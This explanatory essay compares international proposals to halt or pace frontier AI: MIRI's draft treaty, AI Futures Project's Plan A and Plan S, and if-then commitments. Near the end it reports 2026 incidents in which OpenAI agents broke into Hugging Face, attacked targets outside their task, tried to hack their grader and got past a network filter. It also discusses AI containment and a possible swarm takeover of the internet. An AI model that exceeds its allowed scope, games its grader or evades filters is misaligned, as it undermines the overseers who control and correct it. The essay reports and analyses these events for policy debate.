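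The Council approves such inspections only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The earlier version required only a simple majority. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but it would not reveal what was in the building. To find that out, each power would depend on whistleblowers and on its own satellites and spies, which the other promises not to interfere with. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and it cancels any secrecy contract that would keep whistleblowers from reporting a violation.

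If a country or company keeps trying to build superintelligence, the parties can take "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, they would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. A country that did so would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. The parties may also take these measures against countries that never joined.

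Scher and colleagues argue that if the threat is explicit, countries are less likely to test or misuse it. That seems plausible for a small country with one illegal data centre, but is much less plausible between the United States and China, because a strike by one nuclear power on the other could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to avert. Between those two, the agreement depends mainly on each being confident that it would detect the other's violations early.

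### Six stages from here to the agreement

The earlier version advised against smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand and might not become clearer in time. The November 2025 report still argues for the full agreement, but it adds a six-stage route to it for governments that are not yet willing to halt AI development. Scher and colleagues call this route "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". MIRI does not expect countries to go directly from where they are now to the full agreement, though it thinks a crisis or a surge of public support could quickly change that.

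Stage One opens with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese heads of state promise not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids, hospitals or elections. Each country starts to track the chips and AI research on its own territory and publishes a limited account of what it finds. Engineers begin work on verification methods. The burden is small because nobody has to stop training AI, but by the end each government knows roughly what chips and research it has and could make promises about them.

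In Stage Two, senior officials set up secure lines to each other, and the two countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports cover each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not its weights or algorithms. Each side also gives notice before a major training run. Each can then check the other's declarations against its own intelligence, and is less likely to mistake an ordinary project for preparation for an attack. Other countries begin to report voluntarily in the same format.

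Stage Three is for negotiating the ban on large training runs and the rules on chips and research. Meanwhile, the two countries test methods for checking what chips are being used for. They would learn whether inspectors can distinguish inference from training before either country relied on that ability for its security.

The agreement and all its limits take effect in Stage Four. In Stage Five, governments use the halt to work on the problems superintelligence would raise, including alignment, mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Stage Six is the safe development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and experts agree that their methods work. Another possible condition is that development takes place in a single, globally monitored project. A laboratory like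 GUARD could therefore appear in this plan too, but at the end of the halt.

The first three stages restrict some uses of AI but set no binding limit on training. They have no dates or exit conditions, and governments move to the next stage when they are politically ready. Companies could keep training larger models for as long as these preparatory stages last.

Scher and colleagues also list measures that could begin immediately, most of them for the United States. The government could find out where the world's AI chips are and how smugglers move them. It could pay for research into chips that report their own location and workload, and test verification methods with satellite images. AI companies could give officials confidential reports on their latest systems. The two powers could set up hotlines, and every country could refrain from building secret data centres. One country could do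 much of this alone, and much of it would be useful even without an agreement. These measures, too, mostly gather information, and none of them caps training.

### Why some monitoring has to come first

Nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues' proposed schedule for registering clusters shows how early that knowledge is needed. The times again assume that chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half speed.

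| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of up to 1,000 chips, officials would find the chips at about the time the owner could finish a forbidden run, or a little before. But one of the largest clusters, with 100,000 chips, could pass the limit in an afternoon, so an inspector who started looking on the first day might arrive too late. Scher and colleagues therefore want authorities to be tracking every cluster above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect. The schedule does not quite match the text of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to register all clusters above 16 chips. The schedule allows two years, which seems more realistic for the smallest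 clusters, since people can keep them almost anywhere.

Starting early would also help with trust. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the United States learned only after signing how many chips it could not account for, it would have reason to suspect a secret project from the start. China would have similar doubts about American military facilities. Years of declarations that each side could check against its own intelligence would make these suspicions easier to resolve.

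Governments would need to know where chips are before the halt begins, but they would not yet need to be able to verify what the chips are doing, because they could switch them off. Scher and colleagues prefer to monitor chips, since people would otherwise lose the services that run on them. They would start with human inspectors and switch off any chips the inspectors could not check, because chips that reliably report their own use might take two to five more years to develop.

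The length of the preparation matters a great deal because delay has its own drawbacks. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate the large data centres within days or weeks. If they are right, technical reasons would justify a few months of monitoring before the limits took effect, but hardly several years. The early stages would be slow mainly because governments are not yet convinced.

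Waiting could also make the limits inadequate. An agreement made before anyone has trained a dangerous model only has to prevent training. If such a model already exists, officials must also control how people use it, which means checking what chips are computing as well as how much data they exchange. Scher and colleagues also expect chips to spread to more places over time.

### How long a compute cap would last

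Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g each year. A cap of C FLOP then allows a model that would have needed C × g^t FLOP with the methods of the starting year, where t is the number of years since then. The time until the cap allows the equivalent of some larger amount E is:

t = ln(E ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

With C = 10^24 and E = 5 × 10^26, E is 500 times the cap and about the size of the largest training runs of 2025. A developer who obeys the cap reaches that level after about 5.7 years if g is 3, or about 3.5 years if g is 6.

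Scher and colleagues use a value of 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, also from research published in 2024. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Its estimate of progress was faster than those in earlier work, but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates from about 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

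One of the highest estimates comes from the MIRI team that drafted the agreement. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate the least compute needed to match a level that an earlier model had reached. That amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how one averages the results. The post forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. In the LessWrong discussion under *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one commenter found such rates reasonable for the fall in compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but too high for algorithmic progress. Developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at other work.

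| Source | g per year | Years until a cap of 10^24 allows the equivalent of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 9.0 to 3.5 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.7 (9.0 to 1.6) |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.1 (9.0 to 1.2) |

With unrestricted research, the cap would probably lose most of its force within two to six years, and within nine even at the slow end of these ranges. But these figures are all for a world in which thousands of people work openly on better methods and use ever more compute. The agreement would forbid much of that research and stop the growth in compute. If this brought g down to 1.5, the cap would last about 15 years, and at 1.2 about 34. Nobody has measured g under such conditions, and how long the cap lasts would depend on how well the research restrictions work.

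Some evidence suggests that freezing compute would itself slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older language models with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training. In small models, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ideas at larger scale. Under a cap, developers would keep the gains they already had at 10^24 FLOP but could not get more by training bigger models. However, the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so it is quite uncertain whether the results apply to models near the cap.

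Better training data is a problem for the cap because it can come from models that already exist. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, called its teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the compute. The agreement leaves the large models of 2025 in use, and any of them could be the teacher. Officials could keep distillation off the whitelist for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but nobody would check the smaller runs.

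Scher and colleagues propose that officials test models trained under the cap to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and lower the limits if necessary. The head of the technical body could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers agreed to keep it. The parties would also review the whole agreement every three years.

Lowering the limits works only for a while. At g = 3, officials would have to divide both the cap and the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster by three every year. The cluster limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to a fifth of one after four, which MIRI reckons is about as powerful as a home computer. Governments would then have to monitor people's own machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and are certain that they should not. This is their main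 argument for restricting research, the only measure that lowers g.

A sudden advance would be harder to handle than steady progress. The transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, according to the 2024 paper that Scher and colleagues use. That reduction equals roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. An approach unlike today's might need far less compute still, and officials might have no warning of it.

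### The costs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would require large sacrifices. The world would give up whatever good the next generations of AI might do, AI companies and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would lose its lead in AI. Foreign inspectors in data centres might learn military or commercial secrets. Scientists would lose some of their freedom to do research and publish it, and Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

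They also accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and watch data centres. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave as few as one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be weighing new surveillance against a remote danger.

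The draft by Scher and colleagues preserves AI chips so that people can keep using existing AI. A stricter agreement could have required countries to destroy the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke that agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. If the chips are kept, however, a country that withdrew with its data centres intact could start a forbidden training run the same day. The draft therefore requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its chips, though a country determined to build superintelligence might refuse.

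Scher and colleagues republished the paper in July 2026, in the proceedings of an AI safety conference, and still claimed in the abstract that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They had originally based this claim partly on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing AI research very much. AI companies have since handed far more of their research to their models. An agreement signed now would probably have to restrict what people may ask existing models to do, and the 2025 draft contains little about how inspectors could check compliance with such restrictions.

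## AI 2040: Plan A: an agreed ceiling raised in steps

The MIRI halt could last for decades, but in *Plan A* the world stops training new AI models for only about a year, then resumes under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, though it considers the scenario plausible enough to aim for. *Plan A* assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else act as they would in reality, including cheating when it benefits them. It is best read as a claim about what a competent American government could achieve, not as evidence about whether the country will have one.

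### From the deal to the first new models

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a deal to China. By then, several alarming new models have convinced the US government that it is losing control of events. Its analysts still insist that if the United States slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. AI Futures Project thinks China would accept the deal because its leaders have similar fears and, being behind, would prefer an enforced tie to a race they are losing. If China caught up first, its leaders would no longer have that second reason to accept, and a deal would be harder to get.

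According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure and everyone suspending new training runs, while existing models stay in use. The two governments use this time to bring the world's AI chips under joint control. Chip designers and factories may supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they comply. The AI Futures Project estimates that officials could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips by looking for giant data centres and following sales records.

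The located chips then go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can enter. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment to show each side what the other's chips are doing would take one or two years to prepare. AI Futures Project accepts that a longer delay would make the plan slower, riskier and more expensive, but would still recommend it.

### Raising the ceiling

Training resumes in the early 2030s. The companies that build AI today, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, still train the models and sell them worldwide, but only in monitored data centres and only up to the current ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling by the same amount at the same time. Before each increase, a company has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a catastrophe. Regulators have to judge whether the safety case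 is good enough, because there is no fixed test score or amount of compute that decides it.

The plan also includes a ban that stays the same as the ceiling rises. The deal's first principle is to buy time by forbidding rapid intelligence explosions, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement so fast that AI gains in months or weeks what would otherwise take years.

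Under the plan, companies must publish their training code and algorithms, but not their models' weights, so that regulators can see what they are judging. AI Futures Project calls this Total Research Transparency. Member countries can then forbid methods that look dangerous. The Planned Obsolescence post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the idea as finding out what is scary and no longer doing it. Publication also makes a discovery less profitable, since competitors can copy it at once. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has conceded that this weaker incentive would not slow research enough by itself and that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

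A secret project could copy the published methods too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that about 38 per cent of all progress would leak to such a project under full transparency, compared with 7 per cent if auditors worked in strict isolation. Full transparency would also let the outside world see about 90 per cent of the information relevant to safety decisions, instead of none. These figures are guesses by one of the plan's co-authors, but they show how much secrecy AI Futures Project is willing to give up for better regulation.

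AI Futures Project wants most of the progress to come from building more chips because chips, unlike methods, don't leak. In the scenario, the world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then by between 1.3 and 2 times a year until 2040. MIRI's draft, by contrast, restricts both chip design and training. AI Futures Project argues that with plenty of chips, developers can accept a "safety tax". For instance, they could agree to use only models that reason in readable text, even if models that reason in strings of numbers would reach the same ability with less compute.

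### The stop at the level of top experts

In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. This middle period relies on containing the systems, which AI Futures Project considers feasible at that level but not with superintelligence. Up to billions of copies of these expert-level systems then work on alignment and most other scientific problems.

The level and length of the stop are not fixed. When a sceptical reader raised this under AI Futures Project's announcement, one reply was that the stop should come at a lower level if safety cases fail there, and should last longer if alignment takes more than a few years.

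During this period, the two countries also confine AI-driven industry to monitored economic zones, because a difference in growth rates could let one country crush the other. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)^10, or about nine, in ten years. Growth is still enormous under these limits, and the American government shares out the gains as a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These projections are among the most disputed parts of the scenario, but the order of the measures does not depend on them.

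In the story, governments hand the expert-level systems what AI Futures Project calls the sovereignty layer around 2040, when people are very certain that these systems are aligned. For example, an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. Human leaders would still decide ordinary policy. Moving on to superintelligence requires even more evidence, because a method that works on expert-level systems may fail on far more capable ones. The move to superintelligence comes soon after the handover.

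| Date in the scenario | Permitted | Forbidden | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2029 | Running existing models | New training runs | Nearly all chips located and under joint audit, and rules agreed |
| Early 2030s | Training in audited data centres up to the current ceiling | Models above the ceiling, banned methods, rapid intelligence explosions | Safety cases that justify a higher ceiling |
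| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | Using AI of top-expert level | More capable AI | Very high certainty that these systems are aligned |
| From about 2040 | Giving aligned AI some state powers | Superintelligence without a proven method of aligning it | An alignment method that provably works for superintelligence |

The first condition is mostly a matter of counting and inspection. The rest depend on judgements about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

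### Why AI Futures Project does not want a longer halt

AI Futures Project's main worry about a long halt is that the agreement would collapse. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, until New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, by Astral Codex Ten's count. One of the plan's supplements estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that an AI slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. The race would then resume, perhaps in a worse political climate than today's.

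A complete halt would also let a hidden project catch up with legal AI, which would keep moving ahead under a rising ceiling. If inspectors find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, a government cheating as much as it can might secretly train a military AI on the other 1.5 per cent. AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* uses a different measure, citing an estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. It still puts the risk that a hidden project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20 per cent.

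AI Futures Project's last reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving, which also makes MIRI's compute cap less effective over time. These improvements would eventually make the deal impossible to verify, and AI Futures Project thinks that restrictions severe enough to prevent this would begin to look authoritarian.

Astral Codex Ten adds an argument missing from the scenario's main text. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent continue during a halt, so at some point waiting does more harm than it prevents. All these arguments support finishing within a few decades much more strongly than they support restarting after one year instead of, say, five.

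### Plan S: stop first, then decide

Of the alternatives sketched briefly in the scenario, AI Futures Project takes Plan S, a shutdown of AI development, most seriously. In its preferred version, the world stops making AI more capable for at least three to five years, uses the time to work out a safe way forward, and then resumes much more slowly than in Plan A. Both plans begin with a halt and may end with superintelligence, but in Plan S people work out how to proceed before they build more capable systems, rather than with the help of those systems as in Plan A.

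Eli Lifland, one of the plan's authors, thinks Plan S would be a big improvement on a race but prefers Plan A. He puts the risk that an international deal collapses or loses much of its effect within five years at roughly 35 to 40 per cent, so he wants to make good use of the time available. If the deal collapsed after three years of Plan A, better AI systems would already have done a lot of alignment research and helped governments make decisions. Three years of Plan S would have given people the extra time but much less help from AI. He also guesses that better AI would make the deal more stable, for instance by improving verification, but he is not confident of this.

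Lifland concedes that Plan S is simpler at the start and so harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, a mistaken judgement could lead to the ceiling being raised too fast, causing a catastrophe. If he thought the deal was very likely to hold, he would rate the plans as close, with Plan S possibly better. Even then, he would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes a similar argument with numbers. It estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future from a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 per cent from ten years of crude compute caps, and 20 per cent from no slowdown. The comparison is lopsided because it sets an excellent version of one policy against a clumsy version of the other. It supports the claim that what people do during a slowdown matters as well as how long it lasts, but does not settle whether a well-run Plan S would be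 worse than Plan A.

People who prefer Plan S doubt that governments could run Plan A well. Plan S has an easily understood rule against training new models until there is strong agreement that training them is a good idea. Plan A requires officials to repeatedly tell good safety cases from bad ones, over many years, while companies press for approval. Nobody has yet worked out how to write regulations that make this distinction. Some defenders of Plan S also think that today's level is a natural place for countries to agree to stop, and that once they have passed it, each later stopping point will look more arbitrary.

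A more basic disagreement is whether AI can do the necessary research. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people who use AI to work on alignment to arrive at wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that people who have come that far will not want to hear it. If he is right, the years with AI at expert level would mainly produce false confidence. But Soares also sees some chance that Plan A would produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S, so he does not think trying it would necessarily be fatal.

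People also disagree about how to use a longer halt. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide about superintelligence. One of the plan's authors replied that a large rise across the population would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might just race faster.

### Cutting the chip supply

If the main objection to Plan S is that the halt would not last, one remedy is to make the halt hard to undo. A commenter on the announcement proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy much of their stock of AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories and the equipment used in them. MIRI's draft does not go that far. The commenter estimated that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another halt.

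One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he again worried about a hidden project. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage if everyone else has advanced AI, but it might give a large one if the world has dismantled its computing industry. By 2040 such a project could have improved its methods by a factor of 10 or 100 and be a few years from automating AI research.

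The commenter thought a hidden project would do badly in that world. Most of its chips would fail after about five years, and it could not buy more. He thought spies had a more than 70 per cent chance of discovering it. Even a very capable AI would also need factories and robots before it could win a war, and other countries would notice these. His argument depends on governments staying frightened enough of AI to bomb a violator decades later. Its other weakness is that destroying an industry is much harder to win support for than a pause, although he expected markets to fall steeply when either plan was announced.

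### The danger of extra chips

Building more chips, as Plan A requires, makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, calls the extra chips dry tinder because they would feed an intelligence explosion if the race resumed. He uses AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster:

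speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and those two tenfold increases would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster. By 2040 computing power has grown another hundredfold, and theוspeed-up is about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forbidden algorithms add to the danger because companies have published them, so a country that left the deal could use them immediately.

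AI Futures Project proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival can easily reach them. If the deal fails, each country should prefer destroying its chips to letting the other seize them. Both would keep smaller reserves elsewhere, in proportion to what they had before the deal.

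Davidson doubts that the threat to destroy computing power would work. A country that discovered a violation would have to carry out the destruction and do itself great harm, whereas under nuclear deterrence each side holds back because it expects retaliation. China would have particular reason to hesitate. In 2040 it holds 20 per cent of the world's computing power to America's 35 per cent, but if only the reserves survived, China's share would fall to 8 per cent and America's would rise to 80 per cent. Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. If nobody carried out the threat, Plan A would have left China much closer to the United States in both chips and algorithms than it is today. Davidson sees that as another serious risk, because a Chinese victory could end in a single global dictator.

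Speed may matter less than he assumes, because the danger of an intelligence explosion also depends on how much people know about alignment when it starts, and Plan A is meant to increase that knowledge. Even so, Thomas Larsen himself thinks building the extra chips is a good idea only if hidden projects are a serious concern and both verification and the destruction mechanism are reliable.

Davidson would start the other way round, by freezing the number of chips and letting capability rise slowly through better methods. This has drawbacks, since methods leak more easily than chips and the new designs may be harder to understand. But governments could add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to scrap chips they had already added. This asymmetry seems a good reason to begin with Davidson's order, since nobody yet knows whether quick verification and destruction are possible.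 Davidson supports the overall aim of Plan A and does not claim to have settled the question.

### Disputes over what is safe

Regulators can know where the chips are and still not know whether a new training method is dangerous. The commenter who proposed destroying the chip supply also imagined how regulating such methods might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague account of a method that seems to make its AI slightly smarter, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time it reacts, companies in several countries have copied the method. Months later there are signs that the method makes AI more deceptive, and the president has to decide how hard to threaten other governments over an obscure test score. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor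 of two.

Another critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the countries have no procedure for handling such disputes beyond complaining or destroying each other's data centres. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the countries look at each other's research, discuss anything they dislike and perhaps agree to ban it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that openness would let national regulators compare their rules and negotiate until they match, without a single world regulator. Openness and negotiation help when the evidence is clear, but they help less when one country profits from a method and the evidence against it is weak, which is probably the usual case.

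AI Futures Project worries most about a harmful design that passes every safeguard. It argues that the same thing could happen today, when there are fewer checks. This is a fair answer to people who want no slowdown, but not to supporters of Plan S, who would not approve any new designs.

### Political objections

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president could not do what the scenario requires. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls laws and money, and courts would hear property and constitutional claims. AI Futures Project itself expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Canadian voters might also object to hosting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States can easily attack it.

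A reader of the announcement pointed out that a deal that made Chinese citizens much richer might still weaken the leaders who have to sign it. Someone replied that those leaders' alternative is to lose the race to the United States, and that they could then lose their power or their lives. That is a strong reason to sign only if they believe superintelligence is coming, and the person who replied acknowledged that they seem to treat AI as an ordinary, if important, economic and military technology.

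thezvi's answer to most of these objections is that policies often look hopeless until a crisis makes them necessary. He points out that the American government's response to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, would have sounded fantastical a few months before it happened. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks Plan A unlikely but argues that a partial version, with verification and strong transparency, would still do a lot of good. This is more convincing for inspections than for the growth in chips, which would be dangerous without a reliable way to destroy them.

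### If AI progress stalls

Many critics think the plan is unnecessary because they believe superintelligence is not close. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to respond to it, and he doubts that even a superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. thezvi accepts that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose anything like Plan A.

Astral Codex Ten says that if AI only brings a few useful inventions in the 2040s, none of this really matters. Commenters there objected that it would matter, because a slowdown would then delay those inventions for nothing. One of them suggested a defence, that mistakes would do less harm with ordinary AI than with superintelligence. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* is very favourable but also expresses regret that the scenario includes so little about slower progress.

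In the scenario, governments act only after AI has become the main issue in American politics, so they would probably never sign the deal if AI progress stalled before 2029. A stall after signing would be harder to handle. Inspectors, chip licences and data centres on foreign soil would already be in place. The conditions for relaxing the rules all concern whether more powerful AI is safe, and nobody could test that if such AI were never built.

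## The case against starting with a prohibition

The plans described so far restrict AI before anyone has shown that a particular system is dangerous. Critics do not want to accept the drawbacks of restriction on such uncertain grounds and would rather keep developing AI. They disagree about whether the next step should be a halt when a danger sign appears, slower progress, a pause much later, or a race to keep rivals behind.

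### Stopping when a danger sign appears

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular measure if a particular condition arises. For example, a company could promise that if one of its models can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it will keep the model off the market until its safeguards reliably block such requests. People can accept such a promise without agreeing today on how dangerous AI will be. Someone who thinks this ability is decades away can accept it because it requires almost nothing until then, and someone who expects the ability next year gets a restriction in time. An if-then commitment also restricts only the systems that need it. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would stop anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, which people have used since early 2025 without a catastrophe.

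The best-known voluntary version is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It requires additional safeguards when models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Miotti criticised the policy in 2023 for treating a model as safe until a test shows otherwise.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that works in a similar way. Crossing its compute threshold only brings a model under supervision. They leave the figure to the public AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, which would also revise it and decide how to count the compute. Other treaty proposals they reviewed would start regulation at thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

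This plan puts monitoring before prohibition. The institutes would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings, and could demand a safety case. Auditors would also check the companies' security and management. Member countries would have to pause a model's development only if the institutes found that it posed an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse. The treaty would work only if both the United States and China joined, and no international laboratory like GUARD would be exempt.

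The treaty runs into difficulty when the monitoring institutes cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. It says they should be convinced that the model does not, but it requires a pause only when they determine that it does. Many cases could fall in between. Scholefield and colleagues accept that testing AI is an immature science, and quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

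A bad test result can be ambiguous too, since a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be little help to a would-be terrorist. One researcher, Righetti, suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be much more convincing than an exam score, but trials are slow and companies release new models every few months.

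### The warning signs of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was roughly the kind of danger sign these proposals describe. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting slower development.

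Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so in this case a serious warning sign appeared before a catastrophe, as the if-then view requires. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, governments that start negotiating a treaty after the warning will not finish in time. Inspectors with access to the models and the legal power to order a pause would have to be in place beforehand.

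Someone also has to notice the sign. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

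These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop quickly, even at considerable expense. They are weaker evidence that triggers set in advance would work, because OpenAI seems to have decided after each incident what to stop and for how long. It said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which lets the company decide when that condition is met.

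OpenAI did have a trigger for dangerous capabilities, the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, which is the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach this level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, while reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios and AFP. Crossing the threshold therefore limited access but did not prevent the release. Defenders of if-then commitments can answer that safeguards are the intended response and a halt is only the last resort. But Astra's testers had said that they could not tell whether it was safe, and Scholefield and colleagues' treaty leaves that case open.

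GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example for the if-then view. According to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarised in September, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given in internal tests. But a release decision comes late for a system that can escape. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a trigger for that danger has to work during training or before the company uses the model internally.

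In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A company that sets its own condition for pausing can also remove it, and competition gives it a reason to do so just as the condition comes closer to being met. This is a strong objection to voluntary commitments but a weaker one to a treaty, which would bind competitors as well. Governments also abandon agreements that become inconvenient, however.

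### Slowing down without stopping

By August 2026, people were using "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* said the biggest question in that debate was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei made the best-known case for pacing the following month, in an essay that shares its central phrase with the open letter "Pacing the Frontier".

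Under pacing as Amodei describes it, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. Each leading company would first give a team of outside evaluators access similar to what its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on this order, but he committed Anthropic to outside evaluation straight away because nobody could verify the other steps without it.

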